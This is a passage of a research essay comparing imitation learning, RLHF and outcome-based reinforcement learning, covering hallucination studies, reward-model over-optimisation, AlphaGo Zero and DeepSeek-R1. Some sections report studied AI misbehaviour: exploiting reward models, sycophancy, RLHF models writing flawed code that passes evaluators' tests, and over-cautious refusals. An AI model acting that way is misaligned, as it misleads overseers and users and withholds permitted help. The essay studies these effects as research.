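At each step, the expert follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution. The learner sees only this noisy expert but has to perform as well as the clean expert, which always follows the good policy. Sriraman and colleagues assume that the clean expert is realisable and, in their main results, that the learner knows the amount and kind of noise.

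The number of demonstrations needed can provably grow exponentially with the length of the task, roughly as (1/(1 − η))^T, where η is the fraction of steps that are noise and T is the number of steps. If 20% of steps are noise, only about 1 in 1,000 demonstrations has no noise in its first 31 steps, and about 1 in 5 billion has none in its first 100. After the expert strays, the rest of the demonstration may not show how to continue from the right place.

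With on-policy distillation, the number of attempts needed grows at most with the square of the text's length. The teacher's suggestion for each token is used as a label and isn't added to the text, so a mistake affects only that label. When the noise is unknown, Sriraman and colleagues have a guarantee only when the clean expert never acts at random and the noise is limited and spread over many options. Under similar conditions, sampling at a low temperature can make a model better than the people it copies.

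Researchers tested a version of on-policy distillation in which the student always picks its most probable token. The student had to add 31 numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 7 and writing out the intermediate results. With a clean teacher, most methods worked, and behaviour cloning learned fastest. The researchers then gave the teacher a 20% chance of going wrong at each token, after which everything it wrote was noise. The version that picks the most probable token still reached perfect accuracy, while behaviour cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from over a million interactions.

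In a second test, a small model learned grade-school mathematics from a larger one. At a temperature of 1 the teacher solved 60% of the problems, and every on-policy method beat behaviour cloning. At a temperature of 4 the teacher solved none. One variant of the new method still taught the student something, while all the older methods left it at zero. A student can still learn from such a teacher because the teacher's most probable token is the same at any temperature.

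The theory explains how the learner's own attempts can help even when the expert is realisable, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage in ordinary training comes from noise. The exponential result is a worst case, the experiments were small, and human mistakes are rarely as random as the noise the theory assumes. The method also needs a teacher that can respond at every token of every attempt. Khan, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Blindfolded Controller* that DAgger's repeated labelling is laborious with a human expert but straightforward with a model.

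### Confidence without knowledge

A correct demonstration can still teach a bad habit. Suppose an annotator knows where a minor poet was born and writes the answer, but the model never learned this fact. The imitation loss falls if the model memorises the birthplace, but also if it becomes more likely to name a plausible town whenever someone asks about an obscure poet. Conversely, if the annotator writes "I don't know" about a fact the model has learned, training teaches it to withhold facts it has learned.

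John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised this argument in his April 2023 talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. He said that behaviour cloning was not enough to prevent hallucination (fluent but false statements), and that reinforcement learning could help. According to the news site The Decoder, he traced one kind of hallucination to "pattern completion behavior", in which the model fails to express its uncertainty. Goldberg (2023) made a similar case the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

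Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran an influential early test with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They classed a fact as unknown if the model failed to give it in 170 tries, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong, in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned.

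The most extreme case was a model trained only on facts it didn't already know. If training stopped early, this model correctly answered 96% of the test questions that the original model had answered reliably, but after 50 passes through the data it answered only 56% of them correctly. A model trained for as long on facts it already knew well got 98% right.

That side effect is serious, but it differs somewhat from what Schulman described. The model had become worse at questions it used to answer, which could happen without any change in its willingness to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate the explanations. They first reproduced the effect in a small Qwen model, which lost about 15 percentage points on facts it had known. They then taught it which country each of a set of invented places was in.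 Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes for names.

With 10,000 new facts, the model lost 10.3 points on real places when the facts used realistic names and only 2.1 when they used codes. With a million, it lost 39 points with realistic names and at most 4 with codes. Practice at asserting unknown facts should have done equal damage with both kinds of name, so it probably isn't the main cause. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts mainly interfere with old facts about similar things. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to put Milan there too.

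An extra term that penalises the model for moving its probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2. The model still learned nearly all the new facts. This is good evidence that copying unknown facts needn't destroy known ones, but weak evidence against Schulman's argument. The danger he described is greatest for facts the model never knew, and the test questions all concerned facts it had known.

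*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Kang and colleagues that when a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses its training data gave for facts it didn't know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried removing such facts from 3,468 answers written by volunteers. Another model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the base model, Qwen3-4B, answered each question twice. The researchers cut claims the base model couldn't recall consistently, and replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it remained. About a fifth of the claims that required factual knowledge failed the test.

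They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people:

| Training answers | Refusals | Share of claims that were supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the volunteers wrote them | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| Without claims the model couldn't recall | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 |

The second model made far fewer false claims, but it also made only half as many true ones. It was sometimes too cautious and refused some requests for creative writing.

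Since the rewritten data contained more refusals, the model might have just copied those. To check this, Becker and colleagues trained three more models on data with 302 refusals each, changing only the share of known claims in the other answers. When those answers contained only known claims, the model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. With half the claims unknown it refused 13, and with all of them unknown it refused 4. The answers also differed somewhat in length, and the test used a single small model. Still, this is the most direct support for Schulman's argument, because examples of asserting unknown facts almost cancelled the effect of hundreds of examples of admitting ignorance.

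### What more demonstrations can cure

If the demonstrator is reliable and the model can represent its behaviour, the model can learn even long tasks from a larger number of varied demonstrations. Variety matters because a driver who watches a thousand similar laps doesn't learn to recover from mistakes. Developers can also demonstrate recovery on purpose. The wrong turns and checks in reasoning models' traces may help because they show recovery. But the recoveries a model needs depend on the mistakes it makes, and the surest way to find those mistakes is to let it attempt the task.

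More demonstrations can in principle overcome random noise, but a long task may require impossibly many. They can't remove the error that remains when a person's steps are too large for the model, though a demonstrator can sometimes write smaller steps. When demonstrations state facts the model doesn't know, adding more of the same kind makes the problem worse. Becker and colleagues fixed much of this problem with demonstrations alone, but they had to question the model to find out which claims to keep.

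Later stages of training can help too. Becker and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. After SFT, it refused 9 of the 500 biographies, and 31% of its claims were supported. It refused 200 after training on preferences between answers, and 229 after RLVR, when 52% of its claims were supported. The stages also used different data, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning itself caused the change.

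DAgger and on-policy distillation need the learner's attempts but no reward, because the expert supplies the right action. Evidence for them therefore supports Karpathy's claim that practice is valuable, but not his claim that a model needs an answer key. A reward becomes useful when the expert's own policy is flawed. In a simulated moon landing, Khan and colleagues used a pretrained model that chose actions from a written description and landed safely in 18 of 20 attempts. A network that copied one of its landings and then trained on reward landed safely in all 20. The difference is only two landings, but the original model had no way to learn from its failures.

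## Why RLHF is a weak form of reinforcement learning

Karpathy holds that a reward learned from human preferences is too close to imitation to take a model far beyond the people who gave those preferences. Whether he is right depends on what people contribute to the reward and how far a model can be optimised against it before the reward becomes unreliable.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers, most of them generated by the fine-tuned model, for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers to one prompt yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

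The reward model started as a copy of a fine-tuned model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single score r for an answer instead of probabilities for the next token. Its training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into predictions about comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the same curve as in the Rasch model, with two answers in place of a test-taker and a question, so people should prefer an answer with a one-point lead 73% of the time. The loss for each comparison is

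loss = − log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is 0.31 if a contractor chooses the answer scored one point higher, and 1.31 if the contractor chooses the other one. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the scores.

Only differences between the reward model's scores matter, so developers can set zero anywhere. Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the contractors' demonstrations. A positive reward therefore means that an answer scored higher than the average demonstration. Unlike success at imitation, this reward can keep rising after the model's answers outscore the demonstrations.

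The comparisons are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose comparisons they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model thus predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would have. Most of the major RLHF papers don't report how often their raters agreed, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026).

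### The penalty for moving away

In the last stage, when the language model trains against the reward model, the aim is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model at the start of this stage, π is the model in training, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀. InstructGPT's final version also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

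If training could find the best possible policy for this objective, it would be

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that, for any one prompt, the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first term, and the second is at its best when π and π* are identical.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with starting probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. If β is 1, the formula multiplies the probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. After rescaling so they sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. If β is 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981, and the last answer has a probability of 0.91 after rescaling.

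That is a good result if the last answer really is the best. But suppose the reward model is wrong about it, and its true value is −1 instead of 2:

| β | Probability of the last answer | Average score from the reward model | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 1.91 | −0.83 |

The score rises at every step, while the true value improves a little and then collapses. The cause is a single mistake about an answer that the model originally gave one time in twenty. Developers could easily miss the mistake, because raters comparing pairs of answers from the starting model would see that answer in fewer than one pair in ten. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example, in which an answer with a starting probability of 2% earns the highest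 reward although it is the least acceptable of the three.

### Go by human preference

Karpathy criticized RLHF in an August 2024 post called *RLHF is just barely RL*. He imagines training AlphaGo, which learned from winning and losing games, the way developers train chatbots. People choose which of two board positions they prefer. A network learns to imitate this "vibe check" from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and the Go program then learns to reach positions that the network scores highly.

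Karpathy expects the program to play badly. A position that appeals to people may not lead to a win, so the reward is a poor proxy for winning. He thinks a worse problem is that the program would soon find odd positions, unlike any in the comparisons, that the network happens to score very highly.

He argues that reward models for language have both faults. They score answers by what raters tend to like, not by whether the answers solve the problem. And if training goes on too long, the model may start to answer many prompts with something like "The the the the the the", because the reward model gives this nonsense a very high score. Developers can add the nonsense to the comparisons as a bad answer, but with more training the model learns to exploit another weakness, so they have to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. A Go program that trains on wins doesn't have this problem,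 because the rules of Go determine who won, and the program can't get the reward without winning.

Karpathy also wrote that nobody had yet convincingly achieved "actual RL" on a language model at scale in an open domain. DeepSeek's R1 followed within months, but it relied mainly on problems with checkable answers. It didn't provide an objective reward for his example tasks, such as summarising an article or telling a joke.

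### How score and quality come apart

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), two years before the post. The experiment would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the scores the gold model gave the results.

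They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy's score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

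reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b, which differ between the methods, describe how fast the answers improve at first and how strongly over-optimisation makes them worse. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and all the improvement is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

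One of the study's test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten attempts, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, while the gold model gave that answer −0.34. Out of 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about potholes. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the sponge, so the gold model was also unreliable on riddles. The example also illustrates the study's main limitation, which is that it measured how far a proxy falls short of its labels without measuring how well those labels reflect what people want.

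Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same ones four times did not. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score the model could reach at a given distance from its starting point, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. These findings agree well with Karpathy's account, in which developers have to stop before the reward model breaks down.

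Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold score falls at all. Suppose a proxy's score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The share of any gain in score that is real is then, on average,

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

If the reward model's errors vary as much as the answers' true quality, an answer that scores two points above average is typically only one point better. With such errors, further optimisation never makes the answers worse, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher without limit. This supports Karpathy's view that strange answers with wrongly high scores do more damage than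 an imprecise reward.

Gao and colleagues' results are less discouraging than his point that fixing one weakness leads only to the next. Collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model in each of k rounds adds b · d · log k to the formula for reinforcement learning. Two rounds add 0.69 · b · d and ten add 2.3 · b · d, so repeated repairs help, but each adds less than the one before. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which they had not tested.

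These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also proved a limit on how much the answers can improve in a simplified setting:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. K would limit the gain even with a perfect reward, whereas M limits it only because the reward has to come from comparisons. The limit from M rises extremely slowly as M grows. If p is one half, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion comparisons.

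In the experiments, each proxy's best gold score followed this kind of curve closely as the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm, which also has steeply diminishing returns, fitted almost as well. The theory is probably too strict about real reward models, because it treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, while a real reward model can learn from two summaries what makes a third one good. Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues took their labels from a model rather than from people.

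### How a slight preference becomes a habit

When raters share a bias, their comparisons contain it, so even a perfect copy of their judgement would too. A well-known example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not that opinion is right.

The formula for the best policy shows how a weak bias can become strong. Suppose a user states something false, and the starting model is equally likely to agree or to correct the user. Raters prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeable answer then has a lead of log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20 points, and the trained model's odds of agreeing are

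(0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β)

If β is 1, the model agrees 55% of the time, which is how often the raters prefer agreement. If β is 0.1, it agrees 88% of the time.

In this example, β works like the temperature setting in imitation learning, and low values exaggerate the majority's preference. If raters pick the correct answer 60% of the time and β is 0.1, the model gives it 98% of the time, which makes it far more reliable than any one rater. As with the weak chess players, random mistakes disappear, but mistakes that most raters share become more frequent.

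*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the same path from comparisons to a biased reward to the trained model. It cites earlier findings that some kinds of sycophancy become stronger after training on preferences, but notes that researchers often couldn't tell whether the reward, the algorithm or both were responsible. It proposes adding a constraint to training without changing the raters. The model must not become more agreeable than it was before, but otherwise stays as close as possible to the policy that RLHF would have produced.

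### Why judging can be easier than writing

In the 2024 post, Karpathy still calls RLHF a "net helpful" step. His favorite reason is that ranking poems is easier than writing one. He adds that RLHF can train a language model to avoid inventing facts if the reward model is strong enough to detect them.

*Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the clearest early evidence that RLHF can outdo demonstrations. They fine-tuned a model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then trained it with RLHF on people's comparisons of summaries. People preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones it had learned to imitate. On news articles, which it had not been trained to summarise, its summaries were nearly as good as the human ones. A commentary on the study points out that the Reddit summaries varied in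 quality, so beating them doesn't make the model superhuman. In terms of the three caps, the model exceeded its typical demonstrator but not necessarily its best one.

InstructGPT provides similar evidence on a wider range of tasks. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter version's answers 73.4% of the time over those of a model of the same size that had learned only from demonstrations. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. However, the 73.4% figure comes from a comparison with a model that imitated the demonstrations, not with the demonstrations themselves.

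It isn't obvious why training a reward model first should help. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the answers the language model writes during training contain no new human judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that RLHF produces the same policy as fitting the language model directly to the comparisons under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same preferences and training always finds the optimum.

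They then compared the two approaches on Reddit summaries. The direct approach used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one and needs no separate reward model. For the other approach, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and applied DPO to the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The training method was otherwise the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward model. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the version with a reward model had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The reward model could also improve a language model that had already learned directly from the same comparisons.

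Swamy and colleagues explain the gain by arguing that a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. The second stage then only has to search among policies that do well by the standards of a simple judge. As evidence, a reward model much smaller than the language model selected summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one was no better. InstructGPT had also used a smaller reward model, with 6 billion parameters to the language model's 175 billion. Training on more prompts didn't alone explain the gain, since nearly tripling their number barely changed the result.

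The explanation also implies that the benefit should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, so Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which are about as simple to write as to judge. The reward model improved the win rate by only about one point. In the other, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one that a person wrote. Judging by that standard requires the person's summary, and a model that had it could simply write it out. The reward model didn't help at all on this task.

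This evidence is limited to summaries, mostly judged by another model. Both approaches used comparisons, so it does not directly test RLHF against imitating demonstrations, although Swamy and colleagues think the same argument applies there.

Karpathy's thought experiment has a weakness, because it uses a task in which RLHF loses its main advantage. That advantage, which he credits to RLHF later in the post, is that people can judge an output more easily than they can produce one. In Go, judging positions perfectly is nearly the same skill as playing perfectly, since a player who could always tell which of two positions is better could find the best move by comparing the positions that each move leads to. Writing a summary, by contrast, requires a long series of choices, but a reader can judge the result as a whole.

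### Answers that people can't check

Both OpenAI studies measured success by what people prefer, which is also what RLHF trains for, so they can't reveal cases in which people prefer a wrong answer. Such cases will probably become more common as tasks get harder, because people can judge a poem in a minute but may need days to check a long program.

If raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, they have to judge it by how correct it looks. Suppose 60% of them prefer a polished wrong answer to a clumsy right one. The model then gives the wrong answer 98% of the time, by the same arithmetic that turned a 60% majority into 98% reliability. Hiring more raters like them would only make the estimate of that 60% more precise.

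*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether standard RLHF makes a model better at misleading its evaluators, by comparing how accurately people evaluated its answers before and after the training. On programming tasks, the trained model wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had designed. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever answers the evaluators approve, including those with faults they miss.

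*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators tended to trust fluent, well-organised answers, and even filled gaps or explained away contradictions in them. They had trouble noticing logical contradictions and subtle biases, and often skimmed or looked for keywords instead of checking the argument. A reward model trained on such evaluators' judgments would score answers highly for fluency and structure, which a language model can improve more easily than its reasoning.

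### Judgement as the limit

The cap on RLHF is therefore human judgement, not human demonstration. In the example of the hundred problems, nobody can solve the last five. If the model sometimes solves one of them and people can recognise the solution, they can reward it, and RLHF could then take the model past every human demonstrator. If people can't recognise a solution, they will reward whatever looks most like one. Karpathy is right that RLHF inherits a limit from people, but that limit is higher than imitation's wherever an answer is easier to judge than to produce.

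In practice, a reward model can fail long before the language model has learned everything its raters could have taught it. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model's labels were correct by definition, but the gold score still fell because the proxy reward models misjudged unfamiliar answers.

RLHF uses the same algorithm as RLVR, although it has been described as "just barely RL". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating RLHF as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss.

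The fault also appears without a reinforcement learning algorithm. Best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the language model, produced the same rise and fall in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the pattern for DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

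Karpathy's complaint is therefore about the reward. The KL penalty and early stopping keep an RLHF model close to where it started, which makes the training look limited compared with AlphaGo's. Developers need both because they can't trust the reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers. If the reward stayed accurate however unusual the answer, they could weaken the penalty and train for much longer.

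## What reward from real outcomes has achieved

The rules of Go provide this kind of reward, and DeepMind's Go programs are the clearest evidence for Karpathy's fourth premise, that a reward from real outcomes lets training continue past the human level.

### From human games to self-play

The first AlphaGo began with imitation (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). DeepMind trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it with policy-gradient reinforcement learning. A second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, the program searched through possible continuations, using the policy network to narrow the search to promising moves and the value network to help judge the resulting positions. This program beat the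 European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

Some commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee for a mistake, but it turned out to be strong. From its training on human games, AlphaGo estimated that a human would play the move about 1 time in 10,000. A perfect imitator that samples from human probabilities would therefore play it about once in 10,000 such positions, and one that always picks the most probable move would never play it. Sampling at low temperature, which removed the weak chess players' blunders, would remove rare good moves just as reliably. AlphaGo chose the move because its search found that it led to good positions.

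AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, used no human games at all. It had a single network that produced both move probabilities and an estimate of who would win. The network started with random parameters and learned in a repeating cycle:

1. In each position, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows moves that the network considers likely or that have led to good positions so far. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the chance of winning from there.
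2. The program picks its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. These search probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do.
3. The game continues in this way until it ends and the rules decide the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict both the search probabilities and the winner, and the next games use the improved network.

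Apart from a small term that prevents overfitting, the loss for each position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ s(a) · log p(a)

Here z is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 otherwise, and v is the network's prediction of z. For each move a, s(a) is the search's probability and p(a) is the network's.

The second term is the imitation loss again, with the search as the demonstrator. If the network gives a good move a 10% probability and the search gives it 60%, training moves the network towards 60%, and the next search starts from a better guess. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned partly by imitation, but unlike a fixed collection of human games, its demonstrator improved whenever the network did.

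After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips while the older version used 48. Demis Hassabis and David Silver of DeepMind, quoted in Scientific American, wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

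### The better imitator was the worse player

Silver and colleagues also directly compared training on human games with training by self-play. They trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves from a large collection of human games, and it predicted them as accurately as the best earlier systems. At first it also played better than the self-taught network, which had started with random moves, but within 24 hours the self-taught network could beat it.

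The human-trained network remained better at predicting the moves of human professionals, so it wasn't losing because it had failed to learn from them. Beyond a certain strength, playing as experts do is a different skill from winning. This supports Karpathy's second premise more strongly than a plateau in an imitating program's performance would, since a program can plateau merely because its network is too small or its training too short. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the self-taught network also learned from its own searches and the human-trained one didn't.

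Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. A larger version that trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the network played its most probable move and was rated 3,055, slightly below the program that had beaten Fan Hui.

Starting from human games didn't keep a program at the human level either. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but with human games and human-designed input features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online and reached a rating of 4,858. AlphaGo Zero then beat it 89–11. The human material may have held Master back, but we can't tell from the match how much of the difference was due to the games rather than the features. Master was still far better than everyone whose games it had learned from, so later training on wins and losses had removed whatever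 limit imitation imposed.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later in training it more often chose variations that were previously unknown. Ladders, long capturing sequences that can run right across the board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A curriculum ordered by human difficulty would have introduced ladders too early, much as annotators misjudge which steps are hard for a language model.

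### What Go has that most tasks lack

The reward in Go is exact and takes almost no effort to compute. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move, and no person had to score them. The rules also determine the position that follows any move, so the program can try out moves in its search without playing them in the actual game.

Self-play also gives the player something to learn from in nearly every game, because the opponent is always about as strong as the player and one side wins while the other loses. By contrast, a language model learns nothing from a mathematics problem that it fails on every attempt.

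A request for a joke about pelicans has none of these features. A program that learned Go from human preferences, as Karpathy imagined, would play the same game but lack the exact reward. Competition mathematics falls in between. A computer can instantly check a final answer against the answer key, but a faulty argument may still reach the right number, and somebody has to supply the problems.

### A language model that skipped the worked solutions

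In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how far a language model could get with this kind of reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a version of which later appeared in *Nature*, describes two models. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without SFT. Despite its name, it was built on a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, that had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, whereas AlphaGo Zero had started from nothing.

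The prompt required the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but gave no advice about how to reason. The model attempted each question 16 times. A program rewarded each attempt for accuracy, based on whether the final answer matched the known one or the code passed a set of tests, and separately for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. GRPO then compared the 16 attempts with one another. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each. The total, about 5.3 million attempts, is close to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run.

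DeepSeek also gave the model more freedom than developers usually allow in RLHF. It set a very small penalty for moving away from the reference model, and every 400 steps it replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen language models exploit them during long training.

The team did need reward models later, to train the second model, DeepSeek-R1, on tasks such as writing. The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, but they used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 because the model began to exploit them in longer training. With the same algorithm, they could train for thousands of steps on checkable answers but only a few hundred on preferences, much as Karpathy's account of RLHF predicts. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the numbers come from different stages with different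 data.

On the 2024 AIME, the share of correct attempts rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average for human contestants, but that average is only the lowest of the three caps, since the strongest contestants score much higher.

### Longer reasoning without a demonstration of it

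R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check its results, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. In one example, while solving an equation with nested square roots, it squared both sides twice, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. At one point in training, its use of "wait" in such passages increased suddenly.

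The reward didn't depend on length or on whether the model checked its work, but such habits can still spread. Suppose a model checks its work in 5% of attempts and gets 60% of those right, compared with 40% of the rest. Subtracting the average reward of 0.41 gives attempts with a check an average weight of +0.19 and the others −0.01. Training therefore makes checking more common, even though nobody demonstrated it or asked for it.

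The model may have learned to check its work from its pretraining text. Guo and colleagues report that this text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many reasoning traces. Some of the web pages also contained answers that OpenAI's models had written. Guo and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as picking out and improving good solutions from among those the base model could already produce. Researchers dispute whether it does more than that.

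Guo and colleagues give two reasons for skipping human traces. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. R1-Zero's success is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because the model might have done as well or better if it had started with some human traces and then trained on reward for just as long. They also argue that human solutions often omit the reflection and checking that a model needs. This fits the experiment with 50 competition problems, in which training on a reasoning model's traces helped far more than training on expert solutions.

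### Why DeepSeek brought demonstrations back

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a chain of reasoning. The model was also poor at tasks such as writing and general question answering. DeepSeek therefore began training DeepSeek-R1 with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Guo and colleagues describe the motive as mainly "product-driven", because users prefer reasoning that resembles a person thinking aloud.

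The reasoning in these demonstrations came from R1-Zero, a model that had learned by reward, and people mostly contributed the style. R1-Zero generated many solutions, and a program kept the readable ones that had the right final answer. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model used their versions as examples for rewriting the rest, and people checked the results.

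DeepSeek tested R1 at several points in its training. The table also shows results on CNMO, a Chinese high school olympiad, and on a test of how well a model follows instructions.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| R1, first version | SFT on a few thousand rewritten traces | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
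| R1, second version | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| R1, third version | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| R1, final version | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

The first version scored well below R1-Zero in mathematics, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. But imitation alone raised the score from the base model's 15.6% to 59.0%, so demonstrations can evidently teach a model to reason if they come from a suitable source. Most of the 800,000 examples in the later round of SFT were also a model's own correct solutions, which DeepSeek selected after the first round of reinforcement learning.

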